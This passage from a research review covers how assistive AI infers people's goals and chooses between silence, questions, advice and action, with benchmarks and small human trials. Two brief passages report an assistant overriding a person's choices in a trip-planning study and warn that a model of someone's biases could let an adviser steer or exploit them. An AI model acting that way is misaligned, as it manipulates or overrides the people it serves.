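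The models without a memory barely improved over the five days. One of them reasoned only when the image changed, much like Liu's robot, and it rarely offered help. Much of the contrast with Liu's robot is probably because Liu's tabletop scenes each had one obvious next step, whereas at the desk the same change can require different help at different times.

The memory also made the model more likely to act when it shouldn't. It named a job during seconds labelled "none" more often than the more cautious models did. The delay measure doesn't count these false alarms, although repeated unwanted help would soon be annoying. The memory did adapt quickly, however. After the person switched to a routine that included taking vitamins instead of eating cereal, a single overnight revision corrected most of the mismatch.

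These scores come from recorded videos, in which the person can't react to the robot. Patel and Chernova criticized earlier tests for the same limitation. The labels also reflect the researchers' view of when help was welcome. Someone who prefers to get their own milk would have labelled those seconds "none", and the robot could learn this only if that person told it at the end of the day.

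## Using language while acting

People can also tell an assistant what they want while they act, for example that they would rather get the milk themselves. A few words can save the assistant a lot of observation, but people leave out what they expect the listener to work out. If a room has three red keys and only one is useful to the speaker, "Can you pass me the red key?" is a reasonable request, but an assistant that considers only the words has to guess which key the speaker means.

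### What the words leave open

The locked-door puzzles in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* came up earlier as a test of averaging over goals. The paper's main contribution is CLIPS (cooperative language-guided inverse plan search), a method that infers the goal from words and actions together. CLIPS assumes that a cooperative person behaves as follows:

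1. The person has a goal. All possible goals are equally likely at the start.
2. They plan for both parties at once, and tend to choose joint plans that cost little.
3. They carry out their own part and expect the helper to do the rest.
4. Now and then they speak. They look ahead in the plan, pick out a few of the main actions, such as handing over a key or unlocking a door, and put those into a sentence.

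The helper applies inverse planning to this model. For each goal, it computes the joint plan and lists the requests the person could have drawn from it. A language model estimates how likely someone making each request would be to use the words the person used. The weighted average over all the requests is the likelihood of the words under that plan. The helper then combines words and actions:

P(goal, plan | actions, words) ∝ P(goal, plan) × Π P(words | plan) P(action | plan)

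The product runs over the steps so far and includes only the person's actions. If it also included the helper's actions, a helper that had stood still for a while could wrongly infer that the joint plan contained no work for it, and therefore that the person's goal needed no help.

In the red-key puzzle, the person wants one of four gems and asks for the red key, but there are three red keys. They need Key 2, which leads to the yellow gem. The other details and all the numbers here are invented.

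| Gem | Red key it requires | Likelihood of the person's steps | Likelihood of the words | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | Key 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.750 |
| Blue | Key 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.150 |
| Red | Key 4 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.075 |
| Green | None | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.025 |

The words fit three of the gems equally well, because the person would call any of the three keys red. The steps fit the yellow and green gems equally well. Only the yellow gem fits both the words and the steps. The helper then takes the action with the lowest expected cost across all the goals, which is the averaging rule again, and fetches Key 2.

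The helper can use the same calculation to infer what people leave out of their requests. In a household example, the person puts three plates on the table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The helper brings three of each. In another puzzle, the person asks for one red key although their gem requires two, and the helper picks up both.

The researchers wrote 30 grid puzzles and 25 problems in VirtualHome, and compared CLIPS with helpers that used less information. The literal helper worked out what the words requested and did it, without considering the person's goal. The table shows the share of each helper's chosen actions that were right, and how many steps the task took relative to CLIPS.

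| Helper | Right actions, grid | Steps, grid | Right actions, home | Steps, home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 97% | 1.00 | 87% | 1.00 |
| Words and goals, no actions | 90% | 1.26 | 59% | 1.33 |
| Actions only | 43% | 1.68 | 61% | 1.30 |
| Literal instruction following | 65% | 1.55 | 64% | 1.48 |

After doing what the person asked, the literal helper had to leave the rest of the work to them, so some of its extra steps don't come from misunderstandings.

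All these helpers also stopped revising their estimates of the goal once the person had spoken. When the researchers let them keep watching, the actions-only helper caught up considerably. In the grid, 88% of its actions were right, and in the home it needed only 3% more steps than the table shows for CLIPS. Much of the benefit of language therefore came from letting the helper start on the right job sooner.

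The researchers also showed the grid puzzles to 100 people, who chose the right way to help 83% of the time. Their average choices correlated with those of CLIPS at 0.96. This is good evidence that the method interprets requests much as people do, at least in puzzles written so that the context would usually settle the meaning. It is weaker evidence about homes. CLIPS checks every possible goal, and each puzzle had only 4 and each household problem 6 or 12, compared with 661 in NOPA. The simulated person also followed a joint plan, as CLIPS assumes.

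A helper can also mishear a request. *SIFToM* (Ying, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone making a salad who asks for a tomato over so much noise that the software can't distinguish "tomato" from "potato". Its helper accepts the transcript if a language model finds a clear request in it, and otherwise also considers what the person is doing. In a test on 3,080 recordings, most of which had added noise, a foreign accent or a mispronounced word, the helper inferred the right request 74% of the time, compared with 64% for a standard speech-recognition pipeline and 80% for human listeners. Its speedup was 0.36, compared with the pipeline's 0.27. Both used the same transcripts, which had a word error rate of 39%, so the improvement didn't come from more accurate transcription.

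### Speaking only when it changes a plan

CLIPS interprets what the person says but never says anything itself. *GOMA* (Ying, Jha and colleagues, 2024) describes a helper that also decides when to speak. Neither the helper nor the person can see the whole flat, so the helper may have seen plates on the coffee table while the person is still looking for them. The program tracks where things are, where the person probably thinks they are, and what the person probably wants.

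For each fact it is sure of, the program works out what the person would do with and without that fact. It then scores the message:

value of sharing = KL(plan with the fact ‖ plan without it) − *C*

*C* is the cost of a message. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*a*) log(*P*(*a*)/*Q*(*a*))

The sum runs over the possible actions *a*. The helper applies the same formula to its own plan to decide whether to ask for a fact that the person probably has. Saying nothing scores 0, so the helper speaks only if the message would change a plan enough to outweigh the penalty for sending it.

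In one of the paper's examples, the person needs two plates and opens the fridge, and the helper tells them that the plates are on the coffee table. With invented probabilities, the person's plan might change like this:

| Where the person looks next | Without the fact | With the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Fridge | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Cabinet | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Coffee table | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The divergence is 0.9 log 9 − 0.1 log 9, or about 1.76 with natural logarithms. With a penalty of 0.5 per message, telling the person scores 1.26. Telling the person where to find an apple that nobody needs would not change the plan and would score −0.5, so the helper would not mention it.

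Once the person knows the fact, they and the assistant plan from the same information, and their plans become more similar. But the formula measures how much a plan changes, not how many steps the change saves, so redirecting someone to the next cupboard can score as highly as saving them a walk across the flat.

Ying and colleagues tested the GOMA helper in a version of Overcooked where the two cooks are in separate rooms and hot food goes cold if it waits. GOMA gave a speedup of 0.45. Its total cost, which counts steps, messages and penalties for cold food, was 58.1, compared with 65.1 for a silent helper. A helper that reported every finished subtask and regularly asked about the other cook's progress did worse than the silent one, with a total cost of 72.0.

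In VirtualHome, GOMA's speedup was 0.56. A language-model helper called CoELA had also seen objects that the simulated person needed, but it talked only about its own errands. Another helper, which mentioned random objects whose location the person didn't know, did slightly better than staying silent because it occasionally named something useful.

That small advantage disappeared with real people, who stopped paying attention to the helper that mentioned random objects. Twelve participants each did five tasks, one alone and one with each type of helper. GOMA sped them up the most and received the best ratings. Participants felt that only GOMA understood their goal, although CoELA inferred goals in the same way. Hearing a useful remark about the plates evidently convinced people that the helper knew what they were trying to do.

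Sharing facts also helped in a more recent simulation, *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026), in which two language-model agents, one playing the person, worked together in a home. Coordination improved when the robot could observe its partner's current state and the two exchanged knowledge about objects. Instructing the robot to predict its partner's next action lowered task success in nearly all settings. GOMA also relies on predictions, but it calculates them with a planner, so this result is mainly evidence against asking a language model to guess.

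### How the person interprets the helper

People also learn about a helper by watching it move. *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (Yu, Kasumba and colleagues, 2024) describes a fire that a person and an AI can put out only with both a hydrant and an extinguisher. The person is closer to the hydrant, so an AI that expects them to go there whatever it does will make the long trip to the extinguisher. If the person is watching, the AI can do better by heading for the hydrant, because the person will notice and get the extinguisher instead.

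To plan like this, the AI needs a model of how people infer its goal. Yu and colleagues assume that people use a kind of inverse planning and that they expect the AI to act much as a human player would. They therefore trained a neural network to imitate 190 people playing a grid game. It correctly predicted new players' next moves 79% of the time, compared with 45% for predictions that everyone would take the shortest route. They use the network to supply the likelihoods in Bayes' rule and compute a simulated person's belief about where the AI is heading. The AI then trains by trial and error with this simulated person, who adjusts their moves to that belief.

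In the game, each player can reach one star and one triangle. The players score if both end on the same shape without colliding, and they can't talk. The researchers first showed 300 people recordings of players and asked which shape each player was heading for. When the AI had not learned to make its goal clear, people were right about 55% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People did much better when training had rewarded the AI for moves that, according to the belief model, would reveal its goal.

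Another 400 people then played with one of five AI partners. The partner trained with the belief model scored significantly higher than all the others, including one trained only to expect typical human moves. In one layout, it moved upwards at the start to show that it was going for the star, and 10 of 12 people joined it there. A partner trained by playing with itself moved downwards, which was ambiguous, and only 5 of 13 people ended up at the same shape as the AI. In another layout, most of the AI partners waited for the person to commit first, and the belief model made no difference.

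The method depends on people paying attention to the AI. When a simulated person inferred the AI's goal, the belief-model partner scored 0.77 and the partner that expected typical moves scored 0.66. When the simulated person ignored the AI, the belief-model partner scored 0.58 and the other scored 0.63.

The players also had no reason to prefer one shape, so the AI could lead without going against anyone's wishes. At home, the person already has a goal, and clear movements would be more useful for dividing up the work. If the helper heads straight for the plates, the person can leave the plates to it.

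*Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) describes this kind of planning as second-order theory of mind, because the robot reasons about what someone else thinks its goal is. It also allows for an observer whose view differs from the robot's. That matters in a flat, where the person may be in another room and miss a detour meant as a signal.

### When a question costs more than watching

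The helper with a plate and two possible tables could ask, "Which table?" In the invented example from earlier, the person needed a plate with probability 0.9, and putting it on the right table saved 20 steps. A helper that knew the answer would therefore save 0.9 × 20 = 18 steps on average, 4.8 more than the 13.2 saved by handing the plate over without asking. So asking is worthwhile only if the interruption sets the person back by less than 4.8 steps.

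If the person then walks to the kitchen table and its probability rises to 0.9, with the coffee table ruled out, putting the plate there saves 17 steps on average, and an answer from the person would save only one more. The helper may get this evidence without waiting, because it has to fetch the plate whichever table it's for, and the person will often have gone to one of them by the time it gets back. Questions are more useful when the person's actions won't reveal the answer in time. For example, the helper can't tell from someone's route through the kitchen whether they want oat milk until they reach for it.

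*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, an assistant that decides whether to ask the user a question or act immediately. A language model proposes several goals the user might have, and REVOIR simulates how a user with each goal would answer. It asks the question only if the expected improvement in the result outweighs the effort of reading the question and replying.

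A common alternative is to ask whenever uncertainty passes a threshold. The agents in *Dynamic Task Allocation with Dialogue* (2026) send a message when they are too unsure who is doing which task. This approach is simpler, but it ignores whether the answer would change anything. In a test using GPT-5.4-mini on ambiguous written questions, methods that asked to reduce uncertainty were about as accurate as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many clarifying questions.

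Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested REVOIR on simulated cooking tasks in which the user had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. Given examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56% of new users' preferences. An assistant trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. Even an assistant that always asked did about six percentage points worse than REVOIR. However, REVOIR asked all its questions before it started cooking, and the user did none of the work, so it could not learn by watching.

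He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, tested a robot that could both watch and ask. It worked with simulated people over several days, saw the first part of each activity, and then either helped or asked about the person's intention or the specific task. The researchers scored it by

utility = accuracy / (1 + questions per step)

A robot that is right 60% of the time without asking questions scores 0.6. If it asks a question at every other step, it has to be right 90% of the time to score the same. If it asks one at every step, it can't score above 0.5.

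Robots that could ask questions were generally more accurate than those that relied only on observation and memory, but asking more often didn't reliably help. One version that decided when to ask from a few examples in its prompt was accurate largely because it asked so much, while two trained versions did well with fewer questions. The score applies the same penalty to every question, as He and colleagues acknowledge, so it can't reflect that interrupting someone who is carrying a kettle is more disruptive than interrupting someone who is waiting for it to boil.

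Research on human conversation suggests why watching often takes less effort than talking in a shared room. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) reviews studies in which two people worked on a task together. When both could see the work, they got visual feedback without having to ask for it. With less of a view, they talked more to compensate and took longer. People also tend to keep their joint effort low by saying something provisional and correcting it if necessary, which can take less work than composing a perfect instruction.

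A helper can do the same by acting on its best guess and letting the person correct it. When users could correct a wrong answer to a written question, REVOIR asked fewer questions, and the total number of questions and corrections also fell. Rejecting an answer takes only a sentence, but moving a plate from the wrong table may require a walk, and pouring milk can't be undone. The person may also leave a mistake uncorrected. In one of the studies that Poelitz and colleagues review, people were less likely to clear up a misunderstanding when they believed they were working with an AI.

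## Acting compared with only advising

A wrong suggestion changes nothing in the room unless the person follows it, while a wrong action changes the room at once. In the formal model, a helper that takes action *a′* in state *s* leads to each next state *s′* with probability *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a′*), just as the person's own actions do. An adviser has no such direct effect. In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, De Peuter and Kaski write the effect of advice *a′* as

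P(*s′* | *s*, *a′*) = Σ *π*(*a* | *s*, *a′*) *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*)

The sum runs over the person's possible actions, and *π*(*a* | *s*, *a′*) is the probability that they take action *a* after receiving the advice. The advice changes what the person knows or considers, but the person decides what to do. If an assistant picks the wrong table for a plate and carries the plate itself, the plate ends up there every time. If it only suggests that table, and the person would follow the suggestion one time in ten, the plate ends up there only that often.

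A helper has to predict the person's plan and movements so that it doesn't fetch the same plate or block their way. An adviser is much less likely to get in the way, but it has to predict whether the person will understand the advice and follow it. In the human model that De Peuter and Kaski use, the person first thinks of an action *a* of their own, then switches to the suggested action *a′* with probability

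1/(1 + exp(−*β*[*Q*(*a′*) − *Q*(*a*)]))

The *Q* values are the person's own estimates, which may be wrong. With *β* = 1, a person follows a suggestion 88% of the time if they think it is better by 2 points, and 12% of the time if they think it is worse by 2 points. Excellent advice that looks bad to the person therefore rarely helps, and a slightly worse suggestion that they will accept can achieve more.

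The person can also catch an adviser's mistakes before acting on them. A helper has no such check before it acts, so De Peuter and Kaski argue that it must take fewer risks while it is unsure of the goal. But the check works only if the person can recognize bad advice. Someone who doesn't know which cable to unplug will probably unplug the one the adviser names.

Advice saves a person thinking and searching, but they still have to do the physical work. Someone setting a table has to carry every plate, even if an adviser tells them which cupboard to open. Planning a holiday is mostly deciding, so good advice can save much more of the work.

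### When to stay silent, advise or act

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes a way to decide whether an assistant should act. Its example program, LookOut, read the email a user had just opened and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment, depending on which had the highest expected value. The same calculation works if the assistant's middle option is to give advice instead of asking.

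Suppose a helper has one goal in mind, with probability *p*. The right action saves the person 20 steps and the wrong one costs them 15. Correct advice saves 6 steps and wrong advice costs 2. (All these numbers are invented.) The expected savings are

acting: 20*p* − 15(1 − *p*) = 35*p* − 15

advising: 6*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 8*p* − 2

Silence saves nothing and costs nothing.

| Probability of the goal | Acting | Advising | Best option |
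|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −8.0 | −0.4 | Silence |
| 0.4 | −1.0 | 1.2 | Advice |
| 0.6 | 6.0 | 2.8 | Action |
| 0.8 | 13.0 | 4.4 | Action |

Advice is better than silence once *p* exceeds 2/8, or 0.25. Action is better than advice when 35*p* − 15 is more than 8*p* − 2, which is true once *p* exceeds 13/27, or about 0.48. A helper that could not speak would start acting at 15/35, or about 0.43, so the option to advise makes the helper slightly more cautious about acting.

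If the person can't undo the action, such as pouring milk into their tea, and a mistake loses 60 steps instead of 15, the value of acting becomes 80*p* − 60. Acting is then better than advising only when *p* is above 58/72, or about 0.81. The lower threshold stays at 0.25, so advice is now best over more than half of the range of probabilities, compared with less than a quarter before.

The person's state of mind can also change the thresholds. If they are concentrating and any message sets them back by another 4 steps, correct advice saves only 2 steps and wrong advice loses 6. Advice is then never the best option, so the helper should stay silent below 0.43 and act above it, provided it can act without distracting the person. LookOut could not do this, because an unwanted calendar would cover whatever the user was reading. Horvitz therefore recommended a higher threshold for acting when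 the user was absorbed in something else, and a lower one when they were in a hurry and needed the help more.

An assistant can also do only part of a task. When LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user. A kitchen helper could take a plate out of the cupboard and leave it on the counter.

### Advising people with biases

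De Peuter and Kaski used simulated people to test advice on two problems. In the first, the person plans a day trip by choosing from 100 places, weighing their interests against admission prices and walking time. The adviser does not know the person's tastes or whether they have an anchoring bias, which would make them refuse to consider any place more than 500 metres from their current route. About half the simulated people had this bias.

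The adviser keeps probabilities for both the person's tastes and their biases, and updates them according to how the person responds to each suggestion. It plans with a form of Monte Carlo tree search that draws a new combination of tastes and biases for every simulation. Unlike the averaging rule in Fern's model, this search gives some value to learning about the person, so the adviser may make a suggestion partly because people with different tastes would respond to it differently.

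The researchers compared advice with three assistants that acted directly. One watched the person for a while and then took over. Another first asked the person to compare pairs of trips. The third acted by default but handed single decisions back when it was unsure. Over 75 runs, the adviser led to significantly better trips than all three once the person had made 18 choices. A version that could both advise and change the trip itself led to significantly better trips than all three from 8 choices onwards, partly because it could add places that a biased person would have refused to consider. Adding those places improves the trip by the person's own tastes, but it also overrides the person.

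In the second problem, the person runs a business with three products and decides how much of each to make. Making too much adds storage costs, and making too little loses customers. Some people overestimate demand and others underestimate it. The table shows the average reward over 20 runs of 50 decisions each.

| Assistance | Reward |
|---|---|
| None | 123.7 |
| Acts, but hands back decisions when unsure | 163.1 |
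| Watches first, then takes over | 165.6 |
| Advises and acts | 175.0 |
| Advises only | 185.5 |
| Acts with the true goal known | 187.6 |

Only giving advice worked almost as well as acting with perfect knowledge of the goal, and it earned 12% more reward than the best version of the assistant that took over from the person. De Peuter and Kaski found only small differences in how well the methods inferred the person's preferences, and they attribute much of the advantage to the person's ability to ignore bad advice. But the person made all 50 decisions when the assistant only advised, and only the first 10 when it took over. When the person was willing to make very few decisions, it was best for the assistant to act from the start without learning anything about them.

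These simulated people followed the same human model that the adviser used to predict them. The adviser had to infer each person's bias, but its model already included the possible kinds of bias. De Peuter and Kaski did not test what happens when the model is wrong, and they doubt that anyone could build a perfect one for real people.

### Suggestions from smart glasses

An adviser that travels with the person has to infer far more varied goals. For *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents* (2025), Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues recorded 348 people acting out everyday scenes while wearing camera glasses. In one scene, the person puts something in a recycling bin and then looks at another item, and the assistant should offer to look up whether that item is recyclable. About two thirds of the goals are searches like this one. Others include setting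 a timer or adding something to a shopping list, and a few, such as turning on the lights, go beyond advice.

The benchmark has 3,477 recordings, which total 29 hours. Because the participants followed scripts, the researchers knew the intended goal of each recording. A model receives the video, a transcript of any speech, the contents of apps such as the calendar, and descriptions of earlier recordings. (Language models generated the app contents to protect the participants' privacy.)

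When the researchers offered four similar goals, people picked the right one 93% of the time and the best model 84%, on recordings where the video and sound were enough to identify the goal. On the full set, which also included easier questions, GPT-4.1 answered 88% correctly. When it had to write the goal itself, it scored 0.55 on average, where a clearly relevant goal earned 1 and a borderline one 0.5. Choosing a goal from a list is evidently much easier than coming up with one, as an adviser in daily life must do.

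Adding speech, app contents or earlier recordings raised scores considerably in scenes that depended on them. The models had trouble finding one useful calendar entry among many irrelevant ones, though larger models were better at this. Veerabadran and colleagues found that scores rose with size in every model family they tested, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models would probably do better.

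The person always starts the interaction in this benchmark, so the adviser never has to decide whether to speak. Testing that decision would take many more recordings in which the right response is to say nothing.

### Watching for mistakes

*HelpMeOut* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether a program watching someone do a household task notices when the task goes wrong. In its opening example, a person with a cognitive impairment makes instant coffee but forgets to stir it, then picks up a fork to add sugar. The program is told that the task is to make coffee, so it doesn't have to infer the goal.

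Most goal-inference methods assume that people act sensibly, with some random mistakes. The mistakes in the HelpMeOut benchmark instead follow patterns from clinical studies of people with dementia, strokes and brain injuries. The nine types include leaving out a step, doing steps in the wrong order, repeating an action and using the wrong tool. The benchmark has 20,000 synthetic episodes, 12,000 with at least one mistake and 8,000 without. After each action, the program estimates the probability that a mistake has just occurred and lists the types of mistake made so far.

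The next table covers mistakes that become visible before the person finishes. An alarm counts as correct only if it comes at the step where the mistake first becomes visible.

| Monitor | First alarm at the right step | No alarm | False alarms in correct episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 12% | 17% |
| Trained network | 38% | 52% | 12% |
| Planner given the exact goal | 5% | 10% | 62% |

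The results for people come from a smaller set of 60 episodes. On that set, the best language models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, raised the first alarm at the right step in 42% to 50% of the episodes with mistakes, compared with 23% for the trained network. But these language models also raised false alarms in 30% to 77% of the episodes without mistakes.

The planner did badly because it treated departures from its own plan as signs of a mistake. People often do things in a roundabout way that works, so knowing the goal and an efficient route to it isn't enough to recognize a mistake. The trained network was good at detecting steps done in the wrong order but missed 87% of the cases where the person used the wrong object. Omissions, the most common mistake, are hard to detect because someone who hasn't stirred the coffee may still be about to. In the benchmark, an omission therefore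 counts as a mistake only once the person declares the task finished.

False alarms matter more when mistakes are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one task in ten contains a mistake and an adviser is as accurate as the human monitors. In 100 tasks, it would give about 7 correct warnings and 15 false ones, so about two thirds of its warnings would be wrong. If six tasks in ten contained a mistake, as in the benchmark, it would give about 44 correct warnings and 7 false ones. So the same adviser could be valuable to someone with dementia but a nuisance to most other people.

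Wang and colleagues warn that false alarms erode a person's autonomy and trust, while a missed alarm could leave a stove on. They want users and caregivers to set the threshold for raising an alarm. A program, rather than patients, produced their episodes, although two clinical experts judged most of the mistakes plausible. The benchmark doesn't test what the adviser should say after detecting a mistake, or whether the person would then correct it.

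### Doing the task or guiding someone through it

De Peuter and Kaski compared advising with acting when the assistant had to infer the goal. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison when the customer states the problem. A simulated customer contacts technical support because, for example, their mobile data has stopped working. The assistant can change settings on the customer's account, but it can only advise on the phone's settings, which the customer has to change. It asks them to check the status bar, switch off airplane mode or restart the phone, and waits for them to report back.

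In another version of the test, there was no customer and the assistant also controlled the phone. GPT-4.1's success rate was 18 percentage points lower when it had to guide the customer than when it had all the tools, and o4-mini's was 25 points lower. With a customer, GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the 114 tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 49%.

Having to advise rather than act explains only part of the drop. The assistant working alone also received a written summary of the problem and of what would count as solving it, while the one advising the customer had to find this out in conversation. Part of the difficulty was working out the steps, since giving the assistant the exact sequence improved its results with the customer. Both versions also did worse as the number of steps increased. The simulated customer caused some failures too. Barres and colleagues checked 50 telecom conversations and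 found that the customer made an error in 8 of them, and in 3 of those the error made the task impossible.

Newer models have largely closed this gap. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), Anthropic reports a success rate of 99.25% when the customer operates the phone, so giving the model direct control could add at most 0.75 percentage points. *J-tau* (2026) reports scores of 96% to 98% for two large open models on Japanese versions of the telecom test, but only about 30% for a small model.

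These scores also partly reflect how easy the customer is to advise. *Rufus-Air* (2026) tested four assistants with three different language models playing the customer. Changing the customer model moved one assistant's score in the retail part of the benchmark from 57.0% to 80.7%, and one customer model produced the highest scores for every assistant in every part. In the original telecom test, assistants tended to do better with a patient office administrator than with a retired librarian who found technical terms confusing, but Barres and colleagues acknowledge that they did not explicitly model the gap between an expert and a beginner. *MM-tau-p²* (2026) adds differences in expertise and spoken conversations.

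A near-perfect score also doesn't mean that guiding someone is as good as doing the job for them. The benchmark measures whether the phone works at the end, not the time the customer spent finding menus, which an assistant with control of the phone would have saved.

### The case for advice and its limits

A central reason De Peuter and Kaski prefer advice is that it leaves the person in control. The person can reject a suggestion before it does any harm, and an adviser has to make suggestions that people can understand. Responsibility for the result is also clearer, because the person made every change. But someone who follows advice they can't judge isn't really making the decision. De Peuter and Kaski also warn that an accurate model of a person's biases could help an assistant exploit them. An adviser that knows which suggestions someone will accept can steer their decisions without making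 any changes itself.

Advice might also help people learn, because they still do the task themselves, but this isn't guaranteed. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, a 2026 study, describes an Othello player who first asked an AI adviser "where?!" and then sent four more messages that each said only "now?". The player narrowly won with the adviser, taking 33 of the 64 discs. Without it, they averaged 24.0 discs, compared with a median of 28.5 for all players. They had made every move themselves but apparently learned little. One player can't show what usually happens, but this case shows that people can carry out a move without understanding it.

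Advice doesn't help someone who can't carry out the step, such as a wheelchair user who knows the cup is on a shelf they can't reach. But the person who forgot to stir the coffee can stir it once someone reminds them. Whether to act or advise therefore depends on what is stopping the person, as well as on how sure the assistant is of the goal. The answer can change over time. *Situated, Dynamic, and Subjective* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), in its review of earlier research, cites a proposal that AI for elderly people should begin as a tool, then become a coach and finally an advocate as their cognitive abilities decline.

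An adviser also needs the person's attention, which a helper working in another room may not. Horvitz found that people wanted more time to read longer emails before accepting help, so LookOut waited longer before offering it. The studies that Wang, Lee and colleagues review suggest that people generally welcome suggestions between tasks, though some found suggestions during a task especially useful.

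An assistant that only advises still needs to observe the person. In some of the same studies, people objected strongly to home devices that continuously watch and listen, and some remained uncomfortable even after being told that a camera only detected whether someone was there. Participants preferred assistants that used existing records, such as emails and texts. Those records might show that guests are coming to dinner, but not that someone has just picked up a fork to stir their coffee.

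## Trials with real people and real robots

Researchers test most helpers on simulated people, who cost little and don't tire of repeated trials but are unusually predictable. In NOPA's simulations, the same planner controls the simulated person and predicts what they will do. A real person may misread the helper, lose patience with it, or work around its mistakes. Several teams have therefore repeated their tests with human participants, often only a dozen or so.

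### A robot that anticipates the next task

*Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Liu, Hamrick and colleagues, 2016) reports an online experiment with 196 participants that tested whether goal inference makes a team faster and whether people notice. Each participant directed a cartoon figure that worked with a virtual robot to complete five or six tasks as fast as possible. Either of them could do some of the tasks alone, but others needed both at once, and whoever arrived first had to wait. The participant and the robot couldn't talk to each other. The participant clicked on the next task, and the figure travelled there along a curve, so its first few steps did not reveal the destination.

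Everyone worked with three robots:

- The fixed robot divided up the tasks at the start and replanned only if its plan became impossible.
- The reactive robot replanned each time the participant reached a task.
- The predictive robot replanned while the participant was still on the way. For half the participants, it received the chosen task at once, like an oracle helper. For the other half, it inferred the task from the figure's movements, using Bayes' rule and a softmax formula.

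Each participant completed 15 layouts with each robot, then rated the robots on seven-point scales for qualities such as trust, capability and how well they understood the participant's goals.

| Robot | Time per layout, compared with the reactive robot | Average rating, compared with the reactive robot |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.52 seconds slower | 0.72 points lower |
| Predictive, infers the task | 0.47 seconds faster | 0.91 points higher |
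| Predictive, receives the task | 0.69 seconds faster | 1.44 points higher |

The inferring robot inferred the wrong task 27% of the time, and 41% in the hardest layout. It still saved at least half as much time as a robot with perfect knowledge. It competed with the participant for the same task 8.6% of the time, compared with 14.6% for the reactive robot and 18.1% for the fixed one.

The half-second saving is small, and it may not carry over to other layouts, because Liu and colleagues chose ones where simulations predicted a clear difference between the reactive and predictive robots. Participants still rated the inferring robot almost a full point higher, and their preference for predictive robots grew during the experiment, so they were evidently responding to more than the time saved.

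### Household and building helpers with human players

Liu's robot already knew the overall goal, to finish everything on the screen, and had to infer only where the person was going next. In four later trials, the helper had to infer the overall goal.

| Trial | Participants | Rounds | Helpers compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch-And-Help | 12 with a helper, 6 alone | 90 with a helper | Planning; hybrid; planning with a random goal |
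| NOPA | 10 | 40, including rounds alone | NOPA; likeliest goal; random goal |
| AssistanceZero | 16 | 5 each, including practice | AssistanceZero; imitation-trained; expert human |
| MindZero | 12 | 4 tasks each | Qwen3-4B before and after training; Gemini-3-Flash |

In the Watch-And-Help trial, Puig and colleagues gave the players the same view and actions as the simulated Alice. Players clicked on an object and chose an action from a menu. After each round, they rated from 1 to 7 how much the helper knew about the goal, how helpful it was, and how much they would trust it to do its job. The three helpers ranked in the same order as with Alice, and the ratings agreed with the measured results. The one clear difference was that people succeeded more often than Alice with the random-goal helper, because they could work around the conflict.

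NOPA's three helpers also ranked in the same order when real people replaced the simulated person. Puig and colleagues used ten episodes and did not tell participants which helper they were working with.

These matching orders are weaker evidence than they seem. In both trials, one of the three helpers was pursuing a random goal and was almost certain to come last. Only the order of the other two was in doubt, so a match would happen by chance about half the time, not the one time in six expected if all six possible orders were equally likely.

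The AssistanceZero trial had a more informative design. Each participant built a house once for practice, then built the same house four more times: alone, with each of the two AI helpers, and with an experienced human player who couldn't see the blueprint either. The researchers varied the order so that practice wouldn't favour any condition, and participants weren't told which helper they had. Because everyone also built the house alone, the researchers could compare each participant's pace with help to their own solo pace. In Watch-And-Help, the solo step counts came from a separate group, so differences between players could distort the speedups.

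Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 (90% confidence interval 2.7 to 3.5), the imitation-trained helper's at 1.7 (1.4 to 2.0) and the human expert's at 4.0 (3.5 to 4.5). This puts AssistanceZero about 60% of the way from the imitation-trained helper to the expert. Its lead over the imitation-trained helper is secure even with 16 people, because the two intervals don't overlap. Participants particularly liked that AssistanceZero learned from their corrections.

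For MindZero, Zhang and colleagues recruited 12 people at Johns Hopkins University and measured speedup in the simulated home. The speedup was 2.6% with Qwen3-4B before MindZero training, 19.7% after it, and 23.4% with Gemini-3-Flash. In the simulations, MindZero had been slightly ahead of Gemini-3-Flash.

### What "no significant difference" can show

The 3.7-point gap between Gemini-3-Flash and MindZero was not significant (*p* = 0.24). If the two were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 24% of the time, and researchers usually call a difference significant only when that figure is below 5%. There may be no real difference, or the trial may have been too small to detect one.

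The gap and the *p*-value imply a 95% confidence interval from about 3 points in MindZero's favour to about 10 points in Gemini's. A 10-point advantage would be large, since the speedups themselves are around 20%. The results are therefore consistent with both near-equality and a substantial lead for Gemini, though Zhang and colleagues describe the two as comparable.

To show that two helpers are nearly equal, researchers have to decide beforehand the largest difference that would be unimportant, then collect enough data for the whole interval around the estimated difference to fall within that limit. Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many participants, which here would mean 48 instead of 12.

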